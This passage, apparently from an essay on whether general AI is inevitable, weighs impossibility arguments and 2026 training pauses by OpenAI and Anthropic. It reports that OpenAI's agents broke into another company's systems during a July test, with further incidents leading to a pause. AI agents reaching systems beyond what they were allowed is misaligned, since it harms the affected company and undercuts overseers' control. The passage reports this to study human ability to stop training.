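Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue for impossibility on different grounds. They hold that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, so no computer can cope with an open-ended world. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, arguing that models have often seen the questions in training and that developers aim at the tests. Their warning about benchmarks is fair, but their main argument seems to set too high a standard. A sailor can get home without an exact model of the sea. If people manage by making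 rough predictions and correcting their mistakes, we need a further reason to think that machines couldn't.

So neither argument shows that general intelligence is out of reach. But van Rooij and colleagues also argue, without relying on their theorem, that anyone who claims engineers are bound to find something needs to show that they have a method that will find it in a reasonable time. Nobody has shown this for AGI, and Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

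### The choice to stop

Even a method that was certain to work would produce AGI only if people kept using it. In 2026 two leading companies paused some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July. OpenAI also held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards.

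These pauses count against strict inevitability, because they show that the people in charge can interrupt training even when they lose time and money by doing so. They count much less against the claim that competition will eventually produce general intelligence, because a short pause delays development without changing its direction. The companies paused only part of their work, and they presented the pauses as a way to make further training safer. A longer stop would be harder, because each company would worry that its rivals were using the time to catch up.

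The reason for the pauses also matters, because OpenAI hadn't set out to build agents that would break into other companies. At least some of what its training produced was unintended, though its managers could still decide what to do once they knew. So an ability can arise without anyone choosing it, and people can still choose whether to keep training the system that has it, but only if they notice the ability in time.
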